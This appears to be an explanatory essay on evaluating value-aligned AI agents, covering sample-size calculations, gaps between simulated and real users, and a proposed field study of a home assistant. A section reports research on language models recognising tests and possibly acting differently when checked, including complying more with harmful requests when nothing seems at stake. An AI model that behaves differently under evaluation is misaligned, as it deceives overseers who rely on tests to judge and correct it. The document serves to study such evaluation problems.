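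Jahanbakhsh and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments with feeds, which means they published their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. Readers can therefore tell which comparisons the team planned and which it added after seeing the results.

### How many choices a comparison needs

ValuePilot matched about 46% of people's first choices, and GPT-5 matched about 38%. Suppose researchers want to confirm a gap of that size in a new study. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each system predicts a separate set of choices, the number needed per system is:

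*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies. With accuracies of 0.46 and 0.38, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2484 + 0.2356) / 0.0064, or about 590 choices per system. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many choices.

The formula assumes that the choices are independent, but choices by the same person may be correlated. Someone with unusual tastes, for example, may be hard to predict in every scenario. If each person makes *m* choices and the results for one person have a correlation of *r*, the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 11 choices per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the required number doubles. The study would then need nearly 1,200 choices for each system, from about 108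 people. ValuePilot's test had 440 choices from 40 people.

Both systems in that test made predictions about the same choices, so a paired comparison is possible and needs less data. If exactly one of the two systems were right in 30% of cases, about 370 choices would be enough before allowing for clustering. But adding participants does not make up for having few scenarios. All 40 participants saw the same 11, so a system that happened to suit the orange juice scenario could gain up to 40 correct predictions from it.

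Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accounted for repeated choices by fitting a statistical model that let each participant have a different chance of success. The model estimated that the typical participant had a 77.4% chance of recognising the value-based feed, close to the raw figure of 76.1%. The adjustment barely changed the estimate, but a study that treats repeated choices by the same person as independent can still greatly understate its margin of error.

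### Why success in a simulation may not carry over

ValuePlanner always receives a complete and correct list of the relevant facts about its simulated home. A real home assistant might have a door camera covered in frost and a resident who does not mention that she felt dizzy at lunch. An agent that plans well with complete information may plan badly when some is missing, particularly if it does not notice the gap.

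Fixed lists of options also make the task easier. The people in ValuePilot's test could rank only the listed actions, so the system never had to predict that someone would do something else. It also never had to recognise when every listed action was bad and come up with a better one.

Simulated choices also have no real consequences. A participant who says they would share the last of the orange juice doesn't have to give any up, and no government takes office after the simulated election. People may choose less generously when the consequences are real. They may also change how they treat an agent after it lets them down, for example by hiding information from it or switching it off.

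Tasks may be easier for an agent when a language model plays the user than when a person does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examined this with a customer-service test in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. They replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same. They also tested 31 language models as the customer.

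The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach where a person might have objected. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of how closely users resembled real ones, people scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best model scored 76.0. The human participants were also playing customers from written instructions, so the gap between simulated customers and people with a real flight to change could be larger.

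*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the shop tasks. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users stood in least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A designer therefore cannot convert a simulated success rate into a real one by subtracting a fixed amount.

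### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones.

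Some of this may reflect writing style. In a separate experiment, every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's real work the least test-like, and which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

They also point out that a model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing seems to be at stake, so recognition could bias the test results in either direction. But they asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results do not show how often a model considers this unprompted or acts on its answer.

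Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there appear to be no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on its answers. But a model can recognise a test without remarking on it, so it may still recognise the test after the remark is removed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

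Models can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that some of its models had treated real computer systems as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.

When a language model supplies ratings to a separate formula, those ratings could also change if the model detects a test. A prompt about a frail woman, an icy pavement and a locked door probably looks like an ethics test, and a model might rate the danger more carefully there than if the same situation came up among a day's shopping lists and heating schedules. Designers could reduce this problem by building test cases from real logs and placing them among ordinary requests.

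### The case for simulation

Researchers should test how an agent handles ice in a simulation before letting it unlock a real door. There, they can also expose it to fires, gas leaks and falls without hurting anyone, and test combinations of events that might not occur in years of ordinary use.

Several of the tests above are best run in simulation, where researchers can repeat the same evening a thousand times with different weights or wordings. They can also compare what happens with and without the phone call, whereas in a real home they see the result of only one choice. Even to compare real and simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues needed an artificial shop and airline, because they could not otherwise change the customer and hold everything else fixed.

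Simulation is better for finding bad agents than for confirming good ones. If an assistant ignores the woman's weights when it has a complete description of the evening, it is unlikely to respect them when the description has gaps. If it does respect them, researchers still have to test it with real descriptions. They can do this safely by having the assistant record what it would do while people keep making the decisions. These records would show how it handles missing facts and unexpected options, but not the consequences its choices would have had.

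### A field study of the home assistant

A field study would let the assistant act in residents' homes. Each home could use the assistant with its value component in some weeks and without it in others, in random order, keeping the model and harness the same. Before the study began, the researchers would publish each resident's anonymized weights, the planned analysis and the main measure of success, which might be the share of decisions that residents still endorse the next day.

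The log would record the options the assistant considered, its description of the situation, its ratings, its choice and every human correction. When something unforeseen happened, such as a trench in the pavement, raters who did not know what the assistant had done would use the resident's weights to say how its choice should change. The researchers could then apply the definition of adaptation to events that nobody had designed.

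Residents could begin as approvers, whom the assistant would ask before doing anything it could not undo. If they made fewer corrections over time and endorsed just as many decisions, that would be evidence of growing independence. But people may also stop correcting an assistant because they are tired of its questions or trust it too much. The researchers would therefore need to ask residents to review a random sample of the decisions they had let pass.

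Rare accidents would remain hard to measure. If 300 icy evenings passed without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% an evening, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a resident who faced 30 such evenings each winter would have about a one in four chance of experiencing at least one serious mistake per winter.
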